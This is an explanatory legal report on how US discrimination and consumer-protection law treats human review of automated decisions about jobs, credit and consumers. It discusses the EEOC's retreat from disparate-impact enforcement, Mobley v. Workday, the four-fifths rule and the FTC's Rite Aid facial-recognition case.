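# Human approval of automated decisions about jobs, credit and consumers under US civil-rights and consumer-protection law

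## Which laws and agencies govern automated decisions about people

In the United States, employers, lenders, landlords and insurers use software to score, rank or reject applicants. State laws call such software automated decision-making technology (ADMT). A decision that gives or denies someone a job, a loan, a home or something of similar importance is a "consequential decision" in Colorado's law and a "significant decision" in California's privacy rules. No single US law requires a person to approve such decisions. Federal agencies enforce general statutes against discrimination and unfair business practices, which apply however a decision is made. A few states, chiefly California and Colorado, have begun to define a role for human reviewers.

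Hiring shows how these laws overlap. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers now use software to score and reject résumés before anyone reads them. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' websites that ran on systems from Workday, a personnel-software company, and was screened out every time. He sued Workday in federal court in California, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability, and the court has let the case go forward, according to *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (National Law Review, 2026).

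Three federal statutes apply to the rejection of a job applicant, even if no recruiter opened the application. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act covers disability. *Gone but Not Forgotten*, a February 2025 client alert from the law firm Cooley, reminded employers that all three statutes govern their use of AI tools.

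Which state's law applies depends on where the job is. California's regulations on automated hiring tools, in effect since October 2025, extend liability to vendors that act as the employer's agents. Illinois requires employers to disclose their use of AI to applicants. California's privacy rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) and Colorado's ADMT Act take effect on 1 January 2027 and add requirements for notices, explanations and, in some cases, access to a human reviewer.

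Two other federal laws might apply. The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people rights against companies that compile reports on them for employers and lenders, including the right to dispute errors. One issue in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* is whether a vendor's score of a job applicant counts as such a report. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) discusses the case alongside Mobley's suit. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. It could apply to a vendor that made false claims about its tool's fairness, but it gives a rejected applicant no right to sue.

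These federal statutes apply whether or not a person approved the rejection. Title VII would apply in the same way if a recruiter had glanced at the score and clicked "reject". Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that claims against vendors also do not take the employer "off the hook for the outcome".

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Plaintiffs argue discrimination in two ways. One is *disparate treatment*, which means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, as when an employer sets its screening tool to reject everyone over 55. The plaintiff has to prove intent.

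*Disparate impact* means a neutral-looking practice that screens out a protected group at a higher rate and that the employer cannot adequately justify, whether or not the employer intended to discriminate. Suppose a tool marks applicants down for gaps in their work history, and rejects more women than men because more women have left work to raise children. The employer would have to show that unbroken employment is relevant to the job. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts.

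Human approval matters differently in disparate-treatment and disparate-impact cases. In a disparate-treatment case, the parties argue over why the employer acted, so what the reviewer knew and thought can matter a great deal. A disparate-impact case starts from selection rates, which a recruiter reviewing the tool's rejections can change only by overturning some of them.

State laws differ on disparate impact. California's employment regulations cover both disparate treatment and disparate impact, and liability under the Illinois statute depends on effects, but under the Texas AI act, in force since January 2026, a disparate impact does not by itself prove a violation. In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from Regulation B, its rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes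 to Regulation B*. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* reports that a suit in the federal court in Washington, DC, seeks to overturn the change. Lenders still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, so Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises them to keep testing for it.

### What each agency can do

| Body | Main laws in this field | Investigation and enforcement | Power to make binding rules |
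|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) | Title VII; age, disability and genetic-information acts | Investigates charges, seeks settlements, can sue private employers | Procedure only under Title VII; wider under the other acts |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | FTC Act; Fair Credit Reporting Act | Demands documents and testimony; brings administrative and court cases | Yes, through a demanding procedure |
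| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Equal Credit Opportunity Act; Fair Credit Reporting Act | Examines lenders, investigates, sues | Yes |
| State attorneys general | State consumer-protection law, and often civil-rights law | Investigate and sue | Only where a state statute grants it, as in Colorado |
| State civil-rights agencies | State anti-discrimination law | Take and investigate complaints; other powers vary | Varies; California has used it for hiring tools |
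| California Privacy Protection Agency | California Consumer Privacy Act | Audits, investigates and fines | Yes |

An applicant must file a charge with the EEOC before taking a Title VII claim to court. The agency investigates and, if it finds discrimination, tries to reach a voluntary settlement with the employer. If that fails, the agency may sue, but it says limited resources keep it from doing so in every case. Private plaintiffs like Mobley therefore do much of the enforcement.

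The FTC can open an investigation without a complaint. Its consumer-protection staff use civil investigative demands, which require a company to produce documents, testify or answer written questions. The FTC (2025) defines a deceptive practice as one involving a material claim or omission likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. An unfair practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Having a human reviewer is neither necessary nor sufficient to pass these tests.

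Those definitions are broad, but enforcing them is slow. The FTC can order a company to stop after an administrative hearing, and it can ask a court for an injunction. It must go to court to get civil penalties or compensation for consumers, and penalties generally apply only to violations of an existing order or rule. To write a new rule against an unfair or deceptive practice, the commissioners must first have reason to believe it is prevalent, then offer informal hearings with some cross-examination. The FTC has no authority over most banks. The CFPB and the banking regulators oversee them, and CFPB examiners can inspect a large bank's practices without waiting for a complaint.

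State officials have been more active in making rules on human involvement. Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that Colorado's attorney general adopted detailed rules under the ADMT Act on 19 November 2026. State civil-rights agencies work more like the EEOC. In Illinois, for instance, people can bring complaints about discriminatory AI through the state's Human Rights Commission, and repeat offenders face penalties of up to $70,000 per violation.

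The California Privacy Protection Agency regulates automated decisions through privacy law. Its ADMT rules cover notice, access to information and the right to opt out, and it can fine a company after an administrative hearing without first suing in court. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that the California rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds of revenue or data use, whereas Colorado's act covers organisations of any size, including nonprofits.

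### Why guidance does not bind

All these bodies can also publish guidance, such as fact sheets, policy statements and answers to common questions. Guidance gives an agency's reading of the law, which a court may find unpersuasive. A company that disregards guidance breaks the law only if it also breaks the statute or rule that the guidance explains. An agency can make a rule with the force of law only where the legislature has given it that power, and a federal agency must generally publish the proposed rule, take comments and respond to the significant ones. The EEOC set out these steps when it revised its own procedures in 2020.

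The EEOC can make binding rules under the age, disability and genetic-information acts, but its power under Title VII is narrower. Under Title VII, Congress authorized it to issue "suitable procedural regulations" (U.S. Code, *§ 2000e–12*) on matters such as how to file a charge. The EEOC (2016) accepts that its regulations on the substance of Title VII create no new obligations. Congress, not the EEOC, would therefore have to create any binding duty under Title VII to have a person approve automated rejections.

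Guidance still has some legal weight. Under the same section of the U.S. Code, an employer has a defence if it acted in good faith and relied on a written interpretation or opinion of the Commission, even if the Commission later withdraws it. Ignoring such an opinion does not by itself break the law.

Officials can withdraw guidance and informal enforcement policies as easily as they issue them. The EEOC removed its technical guidance on AI from its website in January 2025, though Title VII did not change. In Colorado, the attorney general's office wrote while drafting the ADMT rules that it would concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" as companies adjusted. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that such a statement does not bind later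 enforcement decisions, and asked the office to write the policy into the rules. He was right on the legal point, and a company that relies on such a statement is only predicting how the office will act.

### The joint statement of April 2023 and what followed

The federal agencies' best-known joint guidance on automated decisions was the April 2023 *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, by Chopra, Clarke and colleagues. It said that existing legal authorities apply to automated systems just as they apply to other practices. The four signatories headed the CFPB, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the EEOC and the FTC. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the FTC's press release, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books".

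Each agency gave examples from its own field. The CFPB had told lenders that using a model too complex or opaque to explain does not excuse them from following the law on credit decisions. The Civil Rights Division had argued in court that the Fair Housing Act applies to algorithms that screen tenants, and the EEOC had explained how disability law applies to hiring software. The FTC had required companies to destroy algorithms trained on data that they should not have collected. Chopra and colleagues traced the risk of discrimination to skewed data, to models that even their developers may not understand, and to developers who misjudge how customers will use a tool. They did not call for human approval of automated decisions, and they wrote in a closing note that the document has no legal effect.

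Federal policy has since changed direction. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, and that April he told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. The opinion came from the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, and lawyers disagree about which agencies it binds. National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes it as binding on all federal agencies, while Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* describes it as binding on the EEOC alone. Both agree that it is not a court ruling. The text of Title VII still provides for disparate-impact claims, and private plaintiffs can bring them.

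### Four ways human involvement can matter

A person's part in an automated decision can have legal consequences in four ways:

- *It decides whether the law applies.* California's privacy rules cover a tool only if the business uses it to make a significant decision without human involvement, while Colorado's act depends on whether the tool's output materially influenced the decision.
- *The law requires it before the decision.* California's legislature passed a bill on this model in 2026, SB 947, aimed at employers that fire or discipline workers by AI alone.
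- *The affected person can request it afterwards.* California's privacy rules let a business offer an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision, as an alternative to an opt-out, and Colorado's act has its own form of review after an adverse decision.
- *It is evidence in a dispute over liability.* An employer accused of discrimination can try to show that a person weighed the application independently, and the plaintiff can try to show that the reviewer merely clicked through.

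The same human review can be enough under one law but not under another. If a recruiter understands the tool's score, reads the whole application and has authority to disregard the score, her review may take a California employer outside the state's ADMT rules. Staney notes that Colorado's rules presume a score influenced the decision if the employer looked at it before deciding, and that to rebut this presumption the employer needs evidence of what else the reviewer considered, how much time she had and whether she could disagree. Under Title VII, the employer remains responsible for the rejection whatever the recruiter did, and her review is only evidence of how and why it happened.

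## Employment discrimination law and the EEOC

Title VII, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) have no general rule requiring a person to approve an employment decision, and a manager's approval is not a defence to a claim under these laws.

None of the three steps that Congress wrote into Title VII for deciding disparate-impact claims depends on a manager's signature. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion hostile to most such claims, sets out the steps. The plaintiff must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused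 to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact.

Disparate-impact law also applies to human judgment. The bank in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) had no formal criteria for promotion and left the choice to its supervisors. The Supreme Court held that employees could challenge that discretion for its disparate impact. When an employer adds a manager's discretion to a tool's score, plaintiffs can therefore challenge both. If they show that the effects of the two cannot be separated, Title VII lets a court treat the whole process as one practice.

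An employer can be liable for disparate treatment even if the person who made the final decision was unbiased. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a personnel executive fired an army reservist, relying on accusations made by supervisors who resented his military duties. The Supreme Court held that the hospital could be liable under the law protecting military service, which it called very similar to Title VII. On that reasoning, a recruiter's approval does not make age-based rejections lawful, even if the recruiter did not know that a colleague had programmed the system to reject applicants by age.

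### What the EEOC told employers in 2022 and 2023

The EEOC applied these statutes to software in two technical-assistance documents. It has since withdrawn both, but they record how the agency read statutes that remain in force.

The May 2022 document, on the ADA, described three ways a tool could put an employer in breach. The employer might fail to provide a reasonable accommodation, meaning a change that gives a disabled applicant a fair assessment. The tool might screen out someone who could do the job with an accommodation. Or the employer might use the tool to ask about disability before making a job offer. The EEOC's examples included a chatbot that rejects applicants with long gaps in their work history, including someone who stopped work for medical treatment, and video-interview software that scores speech patterns and marks down an applicant with a speech impediment.

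A claim of this kind does not require group statistics. The EEOC warned that when vendors call a tool "bias-free", they usually mean that they have compared results by race or sex. Disabilities differ from one person to the next, so a tool with equal pass rates across those groups may still unlawfully screen out an applicant with a disability. The agency advised employers to tell applicants how a tool works and how to ask for another format or test. If software cannot fairly measure a disabled applicant, the employer may have to assess that person another way, unless doing so would cause undue hardship. This duty, which employers do not owe to other applicants, is the closest that the federal employment statutes come to a right to a human assessor.

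In its May 2023 document on disparate impact under Title VII, the EEOC treated software that scores or ranks applicants as a "selection procedure", like a written test, and told employers to compare the rates at which different groups pass. It added that an employer might be liable for failing to adopt a less discriminatory algorithm that it had considered during development.

Both documents made employers responsible for their vendors' tools. An employer that relied on a vendor's assurance about selection rates could still be liable if the assurance was wrong. If an applicant told a vendor that a medical condition made its test difficult, and the vendor did nothing, the employer would probably be responsible even if it did not know about the request.

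### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The usual first check for disparate impact is the four-fifths rule in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. The rule compares groups' selection rates, the share of each group's members who pass a stage. The agencies generally regard a rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for disparate impact.

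Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs. A tool decides who advances, and managers then hire a quarter of the remaining men and a quarter of the remaining women.

| Stage | Men | Women | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 500 | 500 | |
| Advanced by the tool | 200 (40%) | 120 (24%) | 0.60 |
| Hired by managers | 50 (10%) | 30 (6%) | 0.60 |

The managers treated both groups alike, so an audit of their decisions alone would find no disparity. But the women's hiring rate is still 60% of the men's, because the managers never saw the 680 people the tool rejected.

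Having recruiters review the rejections may not raise the ratio to 0.80. If they reread all 680 and reinstate one in ten from each group, they add 30 men and 38 women. The tool and the recruiters together have then advanced 46% of the men and 31.6% of the women, a ratio of 0.69. To reach 0.80 without reinstating any men, the recruiters would have to reinstate 40 women. Choosing those women because of their sex would itself be disparate treatment, and Title VII separately forbids employers to adjust test scores or cut-offs by race or sex. The review can lawfully correct the disparity only by finding mistakes that affected women more than men.

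The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb. If ten men and ten women applied and the tool advanced four men and two women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's would be 0.50, but chance could easily explain the difference. Courts therefore also consider statistical significance, and often look for a gap of at least two or three standard deviations. The gap in the example with 1,000 applicants is more than five standard deviations. Even then, the employer can defend the tool as job-related.

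### Why a balanced final result is no defence

Hiring a larger share of the women who got past the tool would not excuse the imbalance, because the Supreme Court rejected that defence in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut required candidates for promotion to welfare supervisor to pass a written test. Of the 48 Black candidates, 54% passed, against about 80% of the 259 white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 11 of the 48 Black candidates (23%) and 35 of the 259 white candidates (13.5%). It argued that this "bottom line", which favoured Black candidates, defeated the discrimination claim.

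The Court disagreed by five votes to four. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that Title VII protects individuals, so an employer cannot make up for excluding some Black candidates by treating others well. Justice Powell argued in dissent that disparate impact is a claim about groups, so the group's final results should count.

In the example above, managers could equalise the hiring rates at 10% by hiring 50 of the 120 women they saw. Under *Teal*, the 380 women the tool rejected could still challenge the screen. But *Teal* concerned a test that candidates had to pass to advance. Where managers read every application and treat the score as one factor among several, a plaintiff will find it harder to prove what effect the score had.

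### iTutorGroup and automatic rejection by age

In 2022 the EEOC sued three companies operating as iTutorGroup, which hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the agency, the companies had programmed their application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, which turned away more than 200 qualified applicants. One rejected applicant reapplied with a later date of birth and received an interview offer. In August 2023 the companies agreed to pay $365,000, without admitting liability, and to adopt new policies and training.

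This was a plain disparate-treatment case. Commentators often called it the EEOC's first AI settlement, although the alleged rule required only a date of birth.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley's suit is harder because he points to no explicit rule and sued the software vendor, Workday, rather than the employers that turned him down. The federal statutes apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday was not obviously either. Proskauer's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* recounts that the court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because he had not adequately alleged that Workday was an employment agency. Mobley then argued that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The EEOC filed a brief supporting vendor liability, a position that the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes as novel.

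In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the agency theory in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday's tools their "traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to the interview stage", as quoted by Proskauer. Lin distinguished such tools from a spreadsheet, which only carries out its user's instructions. Mobley had received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had made the decision.

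Human involvement therefore also affects the vendor's liability. Workday told HR Dive (2026) that it builds its products "with a focus on human decision-making" and does not train its recruiting tools to use or identify protected traits. If its customers' recruiters weighed each application, Mobley will find it harder to prove that they delegated the decision. Evidence that they routinely followed the tool's recommendations would help him.

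In May 2025 the court conditionally certified a nationwide collective action on the age claim. People join such an action under the ADEA by opting in, and conditional certification lets the plaintiffs' lawyers notify potential members. According to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), the court found that Mobley had sufficiently alleged a unified policy of using Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". The standard for certification at this stage is low. The group is likely to number in the millions, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).

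Four further rulings followed in 2026:

- *March: age claims by applicants.* Lin held that job applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite. She found the EEOC's longstanding interpretation persuasive, although it did not bind her. The employment lawyer Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, summed up the order as "not much, carry on", since applicants had brought such claims for years.
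- *May: bias tests.* Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. Workday's lawyers had curated the data, so attorney-client privilege protected it, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.
- *June: California law and disability.* Lin let claims under California's employment discrimination statute proceed even for applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. In Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the firm's lawyers stress her holding that an employer's agent can be directly liable under that statute, even if the employer would not be. Lin also allowed a cancer survivor with asthma to argue that the tools infer illness from signs such as employment gaps. She dismissed a new claim about Asian American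 applicants, which the plaintiffs had added without permission.
- *July: no early appeal.* Lin refused to let Workday take the ADEA question to the appeals court at once, because that would not advance the litigation, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

All these rulings concern which claims can go forward and what evidence the parties must share. None of them decides whether Workday's tools discriminate.

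### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The EEOC backed Mobley but has since stopped litigating the kind of claim he brings. It removed its AI documents in January 2025, and President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 that April. National Law Review reports that the order told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and directed the EEOC's chair to assess every pending investigation and suit that relied on the theory. The agency also cut the jobs of many in-house statisticians and labour economists, whose work Seyfarth describes as critical to cases about unintentional discrimination by hiring software.

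In an internal memo in September 2025, the EEOC told its staff to close, by the end of that month, pending charges that rested only on disparate impact. According to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025), staff were to send the workers "right to sue" letters by the end of October, with limited exceptions. A worker then has 90 days to file a federal lawsuit, without a completed EEOC investigation. One worker whose charge the agency had closed sued the EEOC that October.

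The EEOC made the change formal on 4 June 2026 in its *National Enforcement Plan* (2026). Under the plan, it will not start or continue any litigation based on disparate impact, and will drop the theory from investigations "to the maximum degree possible". The EEOC acknowledges that Congress put disparate impact into Title VII, but argues that intentional discrimination is worse and that an agency with more than 80,000 charges a year has to set priorities. Its listed priorities include diversity programmes that favour applicants by race or sex, preferences for foreign guest workers, and religious accommodation, but not AI.

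Five days later, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. In July, the EEOC proposed to end employers' reports to it on the race and sex of their workforce. In October, the commissioners voted to rescind 2012 guidance on screening out applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

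The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretive rules in the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. According to National Law Review, the agency's published agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Courts could still compare selection rates, because plaintiffs have to prove a disparate impact under the statute itself.

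### The case for the retreat and the reply

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that disparate-impact liability pushes employers to discriminate. Nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so an employer that fears a lawsuit has a reason to adjust its decisions by race. The opinion's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better, and the Supreme Court held that this was unlawful discrimination. The office also objects to the burden of proving that a selection method works. It counts 19 to 34 "essential" items of documentation in the Uniform Guidelines, depending on the type of study.

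On this view, disparate impact is legitimate only for uncovering probable intentional discrimination, so the office narrows each of the three steps. Plaintiffs must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity. Employers need only show that the practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are presumed to be job-related. Any alternative must be just as effective and no more costly or burdensome. An employer would surely argue that a résumé score should be presumed job-related too, because it is like an aptitude test.

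In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that software can reject qualified people for reasons that no one, including the employer, can adequately explain. Disparate-impact law requires the employer to show that the screen measures what the job demands. Burrows, who chaired the EEOC when it published its AI documents, regards this law as one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated hiring.

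The two sides disagree most about unintentional discrimination, such as when a tool penalizes career gaps and the penalty falls mainly on women. If disparate impact serves only to expose hidden intent, the law will seldom apply to such a tool. But in *Griggs*, the Supreme Court found liability although the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel responds that the facts made those findings doubtful.

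The statutory text is also a problem for the office. As the office recounts in its opinion, the Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that plaintiffs carried the burden of persuasion on business justification, and Congress reversed that ruling in 1991. A presumption that tests are job-related largely returns the burden to plaintiffs.

The worry about race-based decisions is better founded, but it applies mainly to changes made after the results are known. An employer that reinstates rejected women to reach a target ratio faces the problem New Haven faced in *Ricci*. An employer that tests a model before using it and drops a feature that does not predict performance has not chosen anyone by sex. The Court in *Ricci* expressly left employers free to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity.

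### What remains enforceable

Disparate treatment is now the EEOC's first priority, and the agency could still bring a case like iTutorGroup. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that statistics can still help to prove intent, including in "pattern or practice" cases, where the plaintiff alleges that discrimination was the employer's regular procedure. Accommodation duties under the ADA also remain in force. The enforcement plan lists "mass denials of accommodations" as an example of a company-wide practice worth pursuing, a category that could include an online test that offers disabled applicants no alternative.

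Age claims are more legally secure than race or sex claims. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly left the ADEA out of its opinion because the Constitution restricts classifications by age less strictly than those by race. However, the ADEA gives employers an easier defence, because they need only show that the practice was based on a reasonable factor other than age.

Private plaintiffs can bring disparate-impact claims under all three statutes. Brooks, DeGroff and Scroggins (2026) tell employers to expect such claims from private plaintiffs and from state enforcers, some of whom have broader statutes. A private case is expensive because the plaintiff needs the employer's applicant data and an expert to analyse it. The award can also be small. Title VII allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination, so a disparate-impact plaintiff is left mainly with back pay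 and a court order to change the practice. Collective actions like Mobley's spread the cost over many people.

The Justice Department's opinion gives employers arguments to use in these cases, but no immunity. Crowell's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the opinion lacks the force of law. It is also not a written opinion of the EEOC, so an employer that relied on it probably could not use Title VII's good-faith defence.

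Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that employers now have to consider whether to keep testing their hiring methods for unintentional bias. A company that stops testing may first learn of a 0.60 ratio from a plaintiff's expert. A company that tests, finds the disparity and keeps using the tool creates evidence against itself, unless privilege protects the results, as in Workday's case. Under either view of the law, changing a faulty screen before relying on it again carries less risk than asking managers to even out the numbers afterwards.

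## The FTC and automated decisions about consumers

When software freezes a customer's account or flags a shopper as a thief, the main federal law is usually section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A company can violate section 5 by making false claims about human review, or by relying on weak human review to control a tool that injures people.

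### The deception and unfairness tests

A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, that is, likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC does not have to show that the claim actually misled any particular consumer, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes in comments to the agency. It also does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead.

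The unfairness test, which Congress added to the statute in 1994, has three parts: whether the injury is substantial, whether consumers could reasonably avoid it, and whether benefits outweigh it. A small loss to each of many people can count as substantial injury, but a trivial or speculative loss does not. The test does not depend on what the company told people.

Suppose a nonbank payments company freezes accounts that its software flags for possible fraud, and advertises that "a trained specialist reviews every freeze". The specialists see only a name and a risk score, approve each freeze in about five seconds, and have never reversed one.

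The advertisement is probably deceptive. A reasonable customer would take it to mean that someone looks at the evidence and can reject the automated decision. The FTC judges the overall impression an advertisement leaves, so the claim can be deceptive even if it is literally true because an employee clicks on every case. The FTC also presumes that express claims are material. This one could easily affect behaviour, since some customers would choose the company because of it, and others would not contest a freeze they thought a specialist had checked. The FTC would not have to prove that a careful review would have changed any result.

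Unfairness is harder to prove because the FTC would have to start by showing a substantial injury. A mistaken freeze that leaves a customer unable to pay her rent causes such an injury, and she could not have avoided it if she had no way of knowing how the reviews worked. But quick freezes also protect customers from fraud, so the FTC would have to argue that proper reviews would prevent enough wrongful freezes to justify their cost and delay. If the software almost never made mistakes, the unfairness claim would probably fail, however careless the reviewers were.

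The company could end the deception by deleting the sentence from its advertising, but it would have to freeze fewer innocent customers' accounts or unfreeze them faster to end the unfairness.

### How Rite Aid's face-matching system worked

The FTC's best-known case on weak human review is an unfairness case. In December 2023 it sued Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters in some of its stores. According to the complaint by the FTC (2023), the system worked in four steps:

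1. *Enrolment.* Employees added photographs of "persons of interest" to a watchlist. Rite Aid trained them to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the list grew to at least tens of thousands of people. Many of the images were blurry or badly lit.
2. *Matching.* Cameras captured the faces of people in the store. The software compared them with the watchlist and gave each possible match a confidence score.
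3. *Alert.* If the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, employees received an alert on their phones. It showed both photographs and an instruction, but generally not the score.
4. *Human decision.* Rite Aid told employees to follow the instruction if they believed the match was accurate. Most watchlist entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if he or she refused.

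The fourth step was an approval gate, where the system waits for a person to approve, change or reject an action. The software could not eject anyone from a store.

Employees nevertheless acted on many false matches. They followed shoppers, searched them, accused them of theft in front of their families and sent them away without their medicines. In one store they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. In another case the software matched a Black woman to a photograph that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". Employees called the police and asked her to leave before they realised the mistake.

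Many of the alerts were plainly implausible. Between December 2019 and July 2020, the software produced more than 5,000 alerts in stores over 100 miles from the store that had added the person to the watchlist. One watchlist entry set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores from New York to Los Angeles. Employees in several places asked shoppers to leave because of those alerts.

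### Why the employees did not prevent the harm

Rite Aid had given its employees little basis for judging whether a match was correct. Its policy called for one to two hours of training, but in nearly all cases it kept no record that employees had received it. The training materials explained how to use the app and add photographs, but they barely mentioned false matches, if at all, and no one taught employees how to compare two faces.

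The procedure for checking a match did not work either. Employees were supposed to call out the name on the watchlist before asking someone to leave, but by July 2020 most entries had no name. Employees recorded thousands of cases in which they asked people to leave because of an alert with no name.

Employees did not see the confidence scores that the software had calculated, which made this worse. Alerts in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group were significantly more likely to have low scores, and low-scoring alerts were more often wrong. Rite Aid had also put the system disproportionately in areas where white people were not the largest group. These areas had about 20% of its stores but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition.

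Employees can make an automated decision harsher as well as correct it. When the instructions in an alert were only to observe the shopper or provide customer service, some employees recorded asking the person to leave more often than they recorded observing.

The employees caught some errors and marked thousands of alerts as false, though the case of the woman matched to the blonde suspect shows that they sometimes noticed an error only after acting. No one can work out what share they caught, because they recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts, although company policy required one for each. Rite Aid also failed to use the outcomes it had. A photograph added in the Bronx in May 2020 set off over 1,000 alerts by July, almost all of them around Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts, and each recorded outcome was a bad match, but the photograph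 stayed on the watchlist.

Rite Aid settled these FTC allegations without admitting or denying them. The allegations fit the first two parts of the unfairness test well. Shoppers lost access to medicines and faced searches and police calls, and they could hardly avoid a system that Rite Aid had told employees to keep secret. On the third part, the FTC asserted in a single sentence that the benefits did not outweigh the harm. A retailer that went to trial would contest that point with evidence about theft, but because Rite Aid settled, no court ruled on it.

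### What the order demanded, and of whom

The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores for five years and gave the company 45 days to delete the photographs and any algorithms derived from them (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, 2024).

The order also set conditions for any other biometric surveillance, and for facial recognition after the ban. They apply to any system that produces matches or alerts about consumers, "notwithstanding any assistance by a human being", so Rite Aid could not escape them by having an employee confirm each match. Several of the conditions concern the employees who operate the system. Rite Aid must:

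- train them at least once a year to judge whether an output is wrong, and teach them about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking;
- record, for each output, any finding about whether it was inaccurate and any action that an employee took because of it;
- review employees' actions at least once a year, and take anyone whose use of the system increases the risk to consumers off it;
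- test the system before using it and every year afterwards, under realistic conditions that take account of the employees' role, and measure whether error rates differ by traits such as race and sex;
- notify people of any potentially harmful action based on an output, unless safety concerns prevent it, and investigate complaints about both the output and the employee's response.

Under the order, Rite Aid may not use a system unless it has reliable scientific evidence that the outputs are likely to be accurate, even if good reviewers check those outputs.

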